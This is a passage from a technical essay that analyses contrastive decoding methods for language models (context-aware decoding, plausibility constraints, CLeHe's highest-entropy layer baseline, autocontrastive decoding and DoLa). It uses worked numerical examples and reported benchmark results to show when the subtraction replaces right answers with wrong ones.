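Suppose an intermediate layer gives C a probability of 0.30 and F a probability of 0.001. The gap between their log-probabilities shrinks to 5.70 nats, and the scores become +0.17 for C and −2.02 for F, so the right token still scores higher. The table adds two baselines that separate the effect of the peak's height from that of the tail's depth.

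| Baseline probability of C | Baseline probability of F | Gap in nats | Score of C | Score of F | F wins once β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 10⁻⁷ | 16.09 | −0.12 | +0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.57 | −0.12 | −2.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 5.70 | +0.17 | −2.02 | 1.03 |
| 0.30 | 10⁻⁷ | 14.91 | +0.17 | +0.28 | 0.24 |

(The scores are for β = 0.25. The last column comes from solving the gap condition for β, which gives G_scored / (G_baseline − G_scored).)

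The second baseline gives C the same probability as the first, but C still wins at this strength because F is a credible runner-up in the baseline. F wins with the fourth baseline, even though 70% of that baseline's probability lies outside C and its entropy can therefore be fairly high. F's baseline probability decides most of these outcomes. The gap between C and F falls by 10.38 nats from the final layer to the intermediate layer, with 9.21 coming from F's higher probability and 1.17 from C's lower one.

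Qiu and colleagues subtract the highest-entropy layer, which will often give the rival token a less extreme probability. High entropy doesn't guarantee this, however, because the tail of the distribution barely affects entropy.

A flatter baseline also doesn't prevent a strong contrast from choosing the wrong token. At β = 5, the intermediate layer's gap only has to exceed 3.47 nats, which it does, so F wins by 16.57 to 5.39. Qiu and colleagues improved Llama-2-7B's accuracy with β = 5, so the right tokens in that model must usually have had a competitive log-ratio as well. With the final layer as the baseline, they used β = 0.25 for every model because they found that higher values severely reduced performance. We would expect this difference from the condition.

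Measurements in post-trained models suggest that gaps of this size are common. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied, on questions asked without documents, the right answer's first token was about 10 nats below the top one. If that distance is typical of tokens outside the peak, a rival wins at β = 1 when the document brings it to within 5 nats of the top token, where it can have less than 1% of the top token's probability. At β = 0.25, it would need about 14%.

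The same inequality describes when the contrast works. If the wrong token leads with the document, the right one overtakes it when the baseline favours the wrong token by enough. In the earlier World Cup example, "Two" led "Three" by 0.22 nats with the document and by 2.08 nats without it, and solving the inequality for β gives the 0.12 found there.

Making the baseline uniform gives every pair of tokens a gap of zero, which rules out false positives but also leaves the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues list this as a special case of their method, which chooses the most probable text under the large model when the small model is uniform. Raising the baseline's temperature involves the same trade-off because it shrinks every gap.

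### Right answers that the contrast replaces

Actual errors look much like the worked example. *Two Views, Two Strengths*, by Lee and colleagues, reports a case in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked "Who plays zoey in i love you man?" and given a passage that contained the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Plain sampling gave Rashida Jones. Context-aware decoding gave Zooey Rice, the name of the character. Without the passage, a model would hardly ever answer this question with "Zooey", so even a small probability with the passage produces a large ratio.

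In another of their examples, the question was when the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the passage mentioned gold medals in 1960 and 1980. Plain sampling gave 1960, and context-aware decoding gave "not provided". That phrase isn't in the passage excerpt, but it makes sense as a reply only when there is a passage to search, so its probability without one was probably tiny. Lee and colleagues explain both errors the same way. They say the contrast rewards tokens that are unlikely without the passage, so it doesn't reward an answer the model already learned in training.

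The subtraction can reward a wrong token even when the right token is not the baseline's top choice. Tao and Agrawal asked a model who voices the T. rex in *The Good Dinosaur*, with and without a passage about the actor Sam Elliott. The model wrongly answered Arlen Ness from memory and correctly answered Sam Elliott with the passage. Context-aware decoding and two adaptive versions of it all answered Woody Harrelson. The decisive gap was between Elliott and Harrelson, neither of whom the model had chosen from memory. Differences between unlikely tokens can be large without meaning much, but the subtraction still counts them in full.

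The passage itself can also cause a lost answer. Asked when the US normalised relations with China, the same model correctly answered January 1, 1979. With a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978, with or without the contrast. A different baseline would therefore not necessarily have restored the correct answer.

Looking at passages that state the right answer helps separate the two causes. Tao and Agrawal built a set of these passages for Natural Questions. They scored the generated answers by exact match and also with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which accepts differently worded answers.

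| Model | With passage, exact match | With contrast, exact match | With passage, judged | With contrast, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 60.4% | 89.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 42.8% | 92.8% | 67.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.2% | 54.4% | 87.9% | 79.0% |

Under the more lenient grading, context-aware decoding still lost 9 to 25 percentage points on questions whose answer was in the prompt. The larger Llama model lost the most.

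These losses show that the contrast replaces right answers, but not that a peaked baseline is the reason. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It took the answers that six models gave to ordinary passages under plain sampling and divided them by whether the answer's text occurred in the passage. Context-aware decoding lowered the overall score by 2.1 points, the net of a 3.4-point loss from answers found in the passage and a 1.3-point gain from the rest. Among answers found in the passage, the losses were larger when the model gave the same answer a higher probability without the passage.

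The gap condition predicts this result, although the test is indirect. It records the baseline probability of the original answer but not of the token that replaced it, and the replacement's probability matters far more in the worked example. When one is high the other is usually low, since a model that puts 97% on one answer has only 3% left for all the others. A direct test would record both gaps at the first token where the two answers diverge.

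*Accept or Repair* also reports that context-aware decoding broke 12.2% of the correct answers on ordinary passages. The 7.1% cited earlier from *Two Views, Two Strengths* appears to describe the same runs. The figures probably differ because the papers grade answers differently. *Two Views, Two Strengths* counts an answer as right if it overlaps sufficiently with the reference, while *Accept or Repair* appears to require an exact match, which would also count a harmless rewording as a broken answer. The lower figure is the better estimate of real errors.

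As the condition implies, a stronger contrast does more harm on ordinary passages. When Lee and colleagues doubled β from 1 to 2 in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, which lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, the loss on these passages grew from 2.1 to 7.7 points. At β = 1, context-aware decoding also gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict the model's memory. A user whose documents mostly contradict that memory might accept the 2.1-point loss for this gain, but a user whose documents mostly agree with it would do better without the contrast.

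### The plausibility constraint

Li and colleagues' answer to both failures was to filter the candidates before scoring them. A token stays in the running only if

p_scored(y) ≥ α · max_v p_scored(v)

They set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The threshold rises with the model's certainty, from 0.02 when the top token has a probability of 0.2 to 0.08 when it has a probability of 0.8. O'Brien and Lewis apply the same rule directly to the logits, so a token's logit must be within log(1/α) of the highest, which is 2.30 nats for α = 0.1.

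The rule removes "NetMessage". In the worked example, C has a probability of 0.90 with the document, so the threshold is 0.09, and F, at 0.05, is removed. C then wins with either baseline and at any strength, including β = 5, because the rule depends only on the scored distribution.

A slightly stronger rival passes the constraint. Suppose that, given the document, C has a probability of 0.80 and F has 0.12, which is above the constraint's threshold of 0.08. With the final layer as the baseline and β = 0.25, C scores −0.27 and F scores +1.38, so F wins. With the intermediate layer as the baseline, C scores +0.02 and F scores −0.92, so the correct token still wins. At β = 5, F beats C even with the intermediate layer and the constraint.

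The filter keeps only tokens within 2.30 nats of the top token in the scored distribution. A surviving token is therefore certain to overtake the top token if its baseline gap exceeds 2.30 times the multiplier.

| β | Baseline gap at which any survivor wins (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 | 4.6 nats |
| 5 | 2.8 nats |

The gap in a post-trained model's final layer is typically 10 nats, which would exceed this threshold at every strength in the table except the lowest. The filter then determines which tokens can be chosen, and among those the contrast favors a token with very low baseline probability over the one that the document made most likely.

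Qiu and colleagues' "Columbia" would probably pass a plausibility threshold of one tenth, because its probability with the documents is high. Neither their formula nor Shi and colleagues' has a plausibility constraint. Adding one would guard against absurd tokens, but the choice of baseline would still matter for a wrong answer that the documents make fairly plausible.

The value of α matters less when the contrast is weak. O'Brien and Lewis found that α had fairly little effect on their results as long as β stayed below 1. The gap condition may explain this. At β = 0.5, a token just below the usual cut-off needs a baseline gap of at least 6.9 nats to win, and their 1.5-billion-parameter baseline may rarely have had gaps that large between credible tokens.

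Even with the filter, O'Brien and Lewis's method lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 72.2% to 69.9% with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The dataset's answer lists were incomplete, and after checking samples by hand they estimated the true figures at about 85.8% and 83.7%, a similar loss. They did not trace individual tokens, so it is unclear how many of the new errors were false positives that had passed the filter.

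### When the constraint switches the contrast off

The filter also solves the "unicorn" problem. When "orn" has a probability of 0.99, all other tokens share the remaining 0.01, so none can reach the threshold of 0.099. This leaves "orn" as the only candidate, so its low contrastive score no longer matters.

The point at which this must happen is easy to find. If the top token has probability p, no rival can have more than 1 − p. Every rival fails the test when even that maximum is below the bar:

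1 − p < α · p, which means p > 1 / (1 + α)

For α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.909. Above it, decoding picks the scored distribution's top token regardless of the baseline or the contrast strength. A stricter α of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.667, and a looser one of 0.01 raises it to 0.990.

The contrast can switch off earlier if the remaining probability is spread out. In the worked example C has only 0.90, but F takes 0.05 of the other 0.10, which leaves at most 0.05 for any third token. No other token reaches the 0.09 cutoff, so C is again the only candidate. If another token held the whole 0.10, it would remain a candidate too.

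This protects a right answer when the scored distribution is both certain and correct. If the model reads the passage about Michael Gambon and gives "Michael" a probability of 0.95, Richard Harris cannot win, however improbable his name was without the passage. If the model were less certain and gave "Michael" 0.75 and "Richard" 0.10, both would survive, and the peaked memory distribution could still decide which one wins.

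The same rule preserves a wrong answer when the scored distribution is confidently wrong. This can happen in retrieval if the model largely ignores the document. In a more extreme version of the World Cup example, again with invented numbers, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.95 and "Three" 0.04 with the document, and 0.99 and 0.001 without it. The document makes "Three", the right answer, 40 times as likely. At β = 1, the contrast alone would choose "Three", which scores 0.47 against −0.09 for "Two". But its probability of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.095, so the constraint removes "Three" and the model answers "Two".

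This second case is the important one for methods that score the final layer against an earlier one, because the errors they are meant to correct include confident ones. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, the usual constraint almost always leaves a single candidate. Lowering α would help only if it were extremely low. Keeping a token 18,000 times less likely than the top one, the average gap in the post-trained Mistral-7B, would require an α below 0.00006. At that setting, F would again be a candidate in the worked example, and it would win with the final layer as the baseline.

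## Choosing the highest-entropy layer as the baseline

The plausibility constraint limits which tokens contrastive decoding can choose, but it doesn't change a peaked baseline. Qiu and colleagues changed the baseline itself. Their method gives the model the question without documents, finds the late layer whose next-token distribution has the highest entropy, and subtracts that layer's log-probabilities. They also changed the scored distribution by giving each retrieved document its own prompt and favouring the documents that produce the lowest-entropy predictions.

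The document weighting is called LeEns (low-entropy ensemble), and the complete method is called CLeHe because it contrasts a low-entropy distribution with a high-entropy one. Only the new baseline addresses false positives, but in three of the four models tested, most or all of the improvement comes from the document weighting.

### The procedure

Each decoding step has six parts:

1. Run the model once per document, each time with the question and the answer generated so far. These runs can go in parallel.
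2. Compute the entropy H_j of the next-token distribution for each document j, and convert the entropies into weights.
3. Average the documents' log-probabilities using those weights.
4. Run the model on the question and the answer so far, without any document, and apply the early-exit readout to each candidate layer.
5. Pick the candidate layer with the highest entropy.
6. Subtract that layer's log-probabilities with strength β, and choose the token with the highest score.

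In symbols:

w_j = exp(−H_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(−H_k / τ)

ℓ* = argmax H_ℓ over the candidate layers ℓ

s(y) = (1 + β) Σ_j w_j log p(y | document j) − β log p_ℓ*(y | no document)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour low-entropy documents. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a τ near zero gives almost all the weight to the lowest-entropy document. At τ = 0.1, the value used for three of the four models, an entropy difference of 0.23 nats makes one document's weight about ten times another's. One document will therefore often have most of the weight in the ensemble, and that document can change from one token to the next.

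Averaging log-probabilities amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, so one heavily weighted document can effectively rule out a token by making it very unlikely. Qiu and colleagues report that averaging the probabilities themselves worked about as well.

Much of the formula is older. 苏剑林 (2023), in *NBCE*, a blog post about processing more text than fits in a model's context window, derived the subtraction from Bayes' theorem. If n documents are independent given the next token, then

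p(y | all n documents) ∝ Π_k p(y | document k) / p(y)^(n−1)

Each of the n factors in the product contains one copy of the model's prior p(y), and the division removes the n − 1 surplus copies. Taking logarithms gives the weighted contrastive score with β = n − 1 and equal document weights. 苏剑林 then made β adjustable, found that 0.25 generally worked well for reading comprehension in an early variant, and replaced the average with the lowest-entropy document. Qiu and colleagues, who acknowledge NBCE as a main source for their code, added the gradual weights and the choice of layer.

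### One step worked through

Take the earlier question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, with invented numbers and only three possible tokens: "Michael" (Gambon), "Richard" (Harris) and "Jude" (Law, who plays the younger Dumbledore). The first document describes Gambon's role and the second is about the films in general. With τ = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B setting, the weights are:

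| Prompt | Michael | Richard | Jude | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.867 |
| Document 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.133 |

The combined log-probability of "Michael" is 0.867 · log 0.80 + 0.133 · log 0.40 = −0.32. The same sum gives −1.78 for "Richard" and −2.78 for "Jude". (These aren't normalised, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Without documents, three candidate layers give the probabilities below. The last three columns show each token's final score at β = 0.25 if that layer is the baseline.

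| Layer | Michael | Richard | Jude | Entropy | Score of Michael | Score of Richard | Score of Jude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.19 | −1.83 | −3.21 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.31 | −1.48 | −3.13 |
| 32 (final) | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.10 | −0.39 | +0.07 | −2.50 |

The rule selects layer 18, and "Michael" wins easily. With the final layer as the baseline, "Richard" would win, even though its probability with the better document is only 0.15. Using layer 24 would also have produced the right answer. To avoid this false positive, the baseline must give "Richard" more than a near-zero probability, and choosing the highest-entropy layer is one way to achieve that.

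### Late layers and contrast strengths

Qiu and colleagues chose τ and β separately for each model, using a subset of the training questions from WebQ, a question-answering dataset.

| Model | Layers | Candidate layers | τ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | even layers from 17 to 32 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | even layers from 17 to 32 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | even layers from 17 to 32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
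| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 31 to 40 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

They searched only late layers so that every candidate would contain some plausible information, and found in preliminary tests that this was faster and slightly more accurate. Without this limit, the rule would probably select a very early layer. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, plotted entropy against depth in LLaMA models and found it highest in the lower layers. Subtracting such a layer's nearly uniform readout would barely change the ranking.

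The candidates include the final layer, so the method can select the baseline it was designed to avoid. This may happen often in Llama-2-13B, where Qiu and colleagues report in their appendix that the last layer had both the highest average entropy and the best performance of the layers they tested. In Llama-2-7B, entropy fell and then rose across the tested layers.

Neither pattern fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the final layer is usually the most peaked. But Huang and colleagues had selected very confident answers, while Qiu and colleagues averaged over ordinary WebQ questions and appear to have used base models. If Qiu and colleagues' code omits the final normalisation, as their formula does, their comparison between layers also partly reflects the size of the hidden states.

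The twentyfold difference in β looks more dramatic than it is. Dividing every score by 1 + β doesn't change the ranking and leaves

log p_scored(y) − [β / (1 + β)] · log p_baseline(y)

The fraction in brackets is 0.83 at β = 5 and 0.20 at β = 0.25. The baseline's weight relative to the documents is therefore about four times as large in Llama-2-7B as in the other models.

One model may need this because, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B have less interference from their own memory, which would leave less for a contrast to correct. The flat baseline may also contribute, since small log-probability gaps need a larger β to have the same effect.

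Another possibility is that the contrast corrects a more basic problem in Llama-2-7B than conflicts with memory. With five documents in one prompt, the model answered only 19.6% of Natural Questions items correctly, about half of Llama-2-13B's 38.0%. Subtracting its final layer at a β of 0.25 raised this to 38.9%. Such a large gain from a weak contrast may mean that the model was failing to produce short answers from the documents at all, but only its outputs could settle that.

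### What the document weighting contributes

The paper's most direct test of the weighting hides the right document among wrong ones. For each Natural Questions item, Qiu and colleagues combined a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer with closely related paragraphs that did not contain it, for a total of 10 or 20. When all the paragraphs shared one prompt, accuracy dropped sharply unless the right one was near the beginning or end. LeEns can't have this problem because it gives each paragraph its own prompt, and it was more accurate than the single prompt for almost all positions of the right paragraph.

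Separate prompts alone were not enough. RePlug, an earlier method that weights documents by the search system's relevance scores, did no better here than equal weights. The search system scored the right paragraph as more similar to the question than the distractors in only about 57% of cases. The model's first-token entropy was generally lower with the right paragraph than with a distractor, so entropy was a better basis for the weights.

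The main experiments used ordinary search results. They covered Natural Questions (3,610 questions), TriviaQA (7,993), WebQ (2,032) and PopQA (14,267), with 5, 10 or 20 Wikipedia passages per question. Averaging the twelve accuracy figures for each model gives:

| Model | One prompt | Separate prompts, equal weights | LeEns | CLeHe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.5% | 22.1% | 34.0% | 43.2% |
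| Llama-2-13B | 42.3% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 49.5% | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.4% | 53.6% | 57.4% | 57.5% |

(For Llama-2-13B, the paper prints an average gain of 3.18 points for CLeHe over the single prompt, but its own twelve scores give 2.50.)

Entropy weights beat equal weights by 3.7 to 11.9 points and the single prompt by 1.0 to 4.3. Adding the contrast to LeEns gained 9.2 points in Llama-2-7B and 0.8 in Llama-2-13B, but made little difference in the two newest models, gaining 0.2 in Llama-3-8B and losing 0.1 in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B with five documents, the gain was largest on WebQ, at 15.8 points, compared with 4.3 on PopQA. The training questions used to set β also came from WebQ.

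The extra computation adds little time on a GPU that can run the prompts together. With 20 documents, CLeHe took 38.5 milliseconds per token in Llama-2-7B, compared with 32.6 milliseconds for the single prompt, and nearly all of the increase came from LeEns.

### What the choice of layer contributes

These averages compare decoding with a contrast to decoding without one, so they don't show whether the highest-entropy layer is a better baseline than the final layer. The first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper compared CLeHe with context-aware decoding, but those methods differ in both document handling and baseline layer. The published version adds an ablation that varies only the source of the baseline, with the scored distribution held fixed and five documents per question. The table averages the ablation's results over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ.

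| Model | Documents | No contrast | Final layer | Highest-entropy layer | Most divergent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | one prompt | 29.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | LeEns | 35.9% | 38.9% | 47.8% | 45.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | one prompt | 44.9% | 48.1% | 46.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | LeEns | 48.2% | 49.3% | 49.2% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | one prompt | 55.8% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 55.8% |
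| Mistral-7B | LeEns | 58.0% | 56.4% | 58.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | one prompt | 60.9% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | LeEns | 61.9% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 61.9% |

With one prompt, the final-layer column is context-aware decoding.

Llama-2-7B shows the biggest advantage for the highest-entropy layer, but it is the one model where the comparison isn't fair, because Qiu and colleagues used β = 5 with the highest-entropy layer and only 0.25 with the final layer. Using the strength that suits each baseline is reasonable for choosing a method, but the difference of 4.5 or 8.9 points then combines the effects of the layer and the strength. Running the highest-entropy layer at 0.25 as well would have separated the two effects. The same rows show that document weighting doesn't always help. With the highest-entropy contrast, Llama-2-7B does better with a single prompt than with LeEns.

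The other three models used β = 0.25 throughout. For Llama-2-13B, the final layer was as good a baseline or slightly better, which is unsurprising if the rule often picks the final layer. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are the best evidence for the new baseline. With one prompt, subtracting the final layer lowered their scores by 3.8 and 1.9 points compared with no contrast, while subtracting the highest-entropy layer did not lower them.

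This result would be expected if a peaked baseline causes false positives and a flatter one prevents them. But in these models, the flatter baseline scored only about 0.2 points higher than using no contrast. A flatter baseline also has smaller gaps between tokens, so at the same β it changes fewer choices, good or bad. The results would therefore look much the same if the highest-entropy layer had simply weakened a harmful contrast. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control baseline with matched entropy.

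Across the three models with matched strengths, the highest-entropy layer beat the final layer in 12 of 18 comparisons, and several of the differences are well under a point. Qiu and colleagues describe the advantage of their rule as consistent and significant. I would call it real in Mistral-7B, probable in Llama-3-8B with a single prompt, and unclear elsewhere.

In the first version of the paper, choosing the layer at every step did slightly better on WebQ than using the best single layer. The gain is small, so the dynamic rule mostly helps by removing the need to search for a good layer in each new model.

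The "most divergent layer" column is the paper's comparison with DoLa, but it borrows only DoLa's way of choosing a layer. The rule measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or how much two distributions differ, between the scored distribution and each candidate layer without documents, then subtracts the layer with the largest divergence. It worked nearly as well as highest entropy in three models, but in Llama-2-13B it more than halved the accuracy of LeEns. One possible reason is that the divergence is greatest when two distributions favour entirely different tokens, so the rule can select a layer that is sharply peaked on an irrelevant token. A highest-entropy rule would tend to avoid such a layer.

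### The false-positive illustration

None of these experiments counts false positives. The paper illustrates the failure directly with the "Columbia" example described earlier, which is from an appendix figure. The accompanying text attributes the low probability of "Columbia" to a low-entropy layer, "typically the last layer", but doesn't give the question, the model or any probabilities. The figure therefore illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

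Independent evidence indicates that the mechanism occurs in practice. About a year before Qiu and colleagues' paper, 苏剑林 (2023), in *Some Supplementary Explanations and Analyses of the NBCE Method*, described output that turned to gibberish as the number of documents grew. The formula averaged all the documents equally and set β to one less than the number of documents, so each added document strengthened the contrast, while the averaging made the top tokens less dominant. 苏剑林 concluded that a model's probabilities are unreliable outside its top few tokens, and that the subtraction amplified this unreliable tail.

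The remedy kept the final layer as the baseline and applied top-p truncation to the distributions with and without documents. Top-p truncation keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. If it removed a token from the baseline, the method skipped the subtraction and used the token's document score alone. This stopped the gibberish, although choosing the lowest-entropy document still gave better results. In the worked example, truncating the final layer at 0.95 would leave only "Michael" in the baseline, so "Richard" would get no bonus for its tiny probability.

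### Later tests and adaptations

Later work supports the document weighting more than the choice of layer. In *Soft-NBCE*, Ji, Li and Song (2026) split long texts into chunks and weighted them with the same exponential formula, without citing Qiu and colleagues. They tried eight values of τ on 100 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) peaked at 0.310 with τ = 0.1. It was 0.284 when nearly all the weight went to one chunk and 0.211 when the weights were almost equal. They also used β = 0.25, but subtracted the ordinary final-layer distribution and used top-p truncation to remove implausible tokens. They did not test a different layer, so their results don't show whether truncation or changing the layer works better.

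Sui, Xu and colleagues point out in *ECD* that the weighting has a weakness, because entropy cannot distinguish ignorance from a question with several right answers. A model asked for the main programming languages may divide its probability among Java, C++ and Python, and a useful document would then get a low weight. Conversely, an outdated fact can produce a sharp distribution around a wrong answer. These objections matter less for the baseline, where high entropy serves to avoid extreme probabilities, whatever the reason for the spread. Sui and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues' work, but CLeHe is not among the five contrastive methods they compared with their own.

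*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by also asking the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The method then contrasts a promising document with a less promising one, so it needs neither a memory baseline nor a choice of layer. It had the best result in 28 of 30 settings, but because it is an alternative to CLeHe's contrast, this result does not test that contrast.

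The closest test of the entropy rule was in a different setting, and its result was unfavourable. Das and colleagues subtract an earlier layer from the final layer under the same prompt, after adjusting some of the final layer's probabilities. They use the highest-entropy layer for factual questions but the lowest-entropy layer for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they switched LLaMA-7B to the highest-entropy layer on TruthfulQA, the share of questions on which it ranked the best answer first fell from 36.1% to 30.2%, barely above the 29.3% for a randomly chosen layer. This does not contradict the retrieval results, because the final layer supplies the scored distribution in their method, but it counts against treating maximum entropy as a general rule for choosing a layer.

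In retrieval, *LFD* (2025) adds an intermediate layer's information to the output instead of subtracting it. Its method for selecting the layer beat random selection by 3.11% on average, so the choice of layer also matters when adding information.

Independent replications of CLeHe are hard to find. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 papers, including DoLa but not CLeHe. The review concentrates on safety, so the omission is only weak evidence that researchers have neglected CLeHe. Qiu and colleagues tested CLeHe only on question answering and only with models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test post-trained models or longer answers.

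## Scoring the final layer against an earlier layer

Some methods contrast two layers without using documents. They run the model once on an ordinary prompt and subtract an earlier layer's prediction scores from the final layer's, so they target the final layer's own errors. They are based on the assumption that predictions improve with depth. If so, a token that gains probability between the two layers is probably a better choice than one that was already likely at the earlier layer.

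### Autocontrastive decoding

Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, applied this idea to GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, and used layer 12 as the baseline. They froze the existing weights and trained a new output head for every second layer, rather than reading layer 12 with the model's own head. The training used about 650 million tokens of text and took about 55 GPU-hours. They also trained a new head for layer 24 so that the two heads being compared had the same training.

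At each step, the method applies the plausibility constraint with α = 0.1 and divides each surviving token's final-layer probability by its layer-12 probability. It then redistributes the surviving tokens' combined probability in proportion to these ratios. Suppose two tokens survive, with final-layer probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and layer-12 probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. Their ratios are 0.83 and 3.00, so the method splits their combined probability of 0.80 into 0.17 for the first and 0.63 for the second. All other tokens keep their original probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues' method rules them out. The result is a complete distribution that works with sampling as well as greedy decoding.

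The main benefit was less repetition. Given the first 32 words of a Wikipedia passage, GPT-2 Medium with greedy decoding often gets stuck in loops such as "the building blocks of the building blocks of". On the WikiText-103 passages, the contrast raised diversity, a measure of how little a text repeats itself, from 0.21 to 0.75. With the model's original final head, diversity rose less, from 0.22 to 0.62. With sampling, which rarely produces loops, the contrast left diversity at 0.96 or above but made the text slightly more similar in topic to the prompt.

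Two other tests suggest that the contrast does more than prevent loops. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict a word that depends on a long passage, the contrast raised accuracy from 43% to 55%. GPT-2 XL, which has about four times as many parameters, scored 51%. Three language-processing researchers also compared texts for 40 prompts and judged those generated with the contrast slightly better overall than GPT-2 XL's.

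The contrast made the probabilities much worse. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next, rose from 30.0 to 57.2 on ordinary Wikipedia text, and from 26.8 to 71.3 with the original final head. This is unsurprising, because within the shortlist the method ranks tokens only by their ratio and ignores how likely they were originally.

Diverse text is not necessarily accurate either. In one example, the prompt was a statement that the first ironclads with all-steel armour included the Italian Caio Duilio. Ordinary decoding repeated the prompt, while contrastive decoding continued it with "in 1230" and then described people with steel shields. Gera and colleagues report anecdotally that their method can increase hallucination.

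### How DoLa works

Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa to make models more factual. It requires no training and reads every layer with the model's own output head. Each decoding step works as follows:

1. Run the model once, and apply the early-exit readout to the final layer and every second layer in a candidate range.
2. Measure how much each candidate's distribution differs from the final layer's.
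3. Select the candidate that differs most.
4. Remove every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability.
5. Score the remaining tokens by log p_final(y) − log p_early(y), and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
6. When generating text, lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared (a repetition penalty of 1.2), then choose the next token.

The measure in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

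JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y P(y) log[P(y) / M(y)] + ½ Σ_y Q(y) log[Q(y) / M(y)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats, when no token has positive probability in both.

The paper's example concerns the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer and has a similar probability at every depth, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the higher layers. With invented numbers and only three possible tokens, the calculation looks like this:

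| Layer | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | Divergence from final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 32 (final) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

DoLa selects layer 16. All three tokens pass the constraint, and their ratios are 1.0 for "Seattle", 8.0 for "Olympia" and 0.22 for "Tacoma". After the softmax, "Olympia" has a probability of 0.87.

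DoLa uses the plain log-ratio, so the multiplier in the earlier gap condition is 1. The right token overtakes the wrong one when the early layer favours the wrong one by more than the final layer does. Here the early layer favours the wrong token by 2.30 nats and the final layer favours it by 0.22.

Chuang and colleagues based the selection rule on how LLaMA-7B's predictions change with depth. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. On a set of news sentences, the most divergent layer was between layers 20 and 30 for 59% of tokens in names, but only 22% of other tokens. This is evidence that predictions about names change late, but it doesn't show that they become more accurate,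 because the test measured only the size of each change.

DoLa uses a repetition penalty because it tends to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning, whereas Gera and colleagues found the opposite. The different baselines may explain this. GPT-2's trained layer-12 head also produces loops, so subtracting its predictions makes loops less likely. An untrained readout from a lower layer may not predict a repetition that the final layer predicts, and the contrast then raises the repeated token's score.

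### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the models scored several true and several false answers. *CHAIR* (2025), a later paper on detecting hallucinations, defines the test's three measures. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one. MC2 is the total probability of the true answers, normalised over all the options. MC3 is the average share of true answers that outscore every false one. In FACTOR, the model chooses the correct continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems.

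| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR News | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
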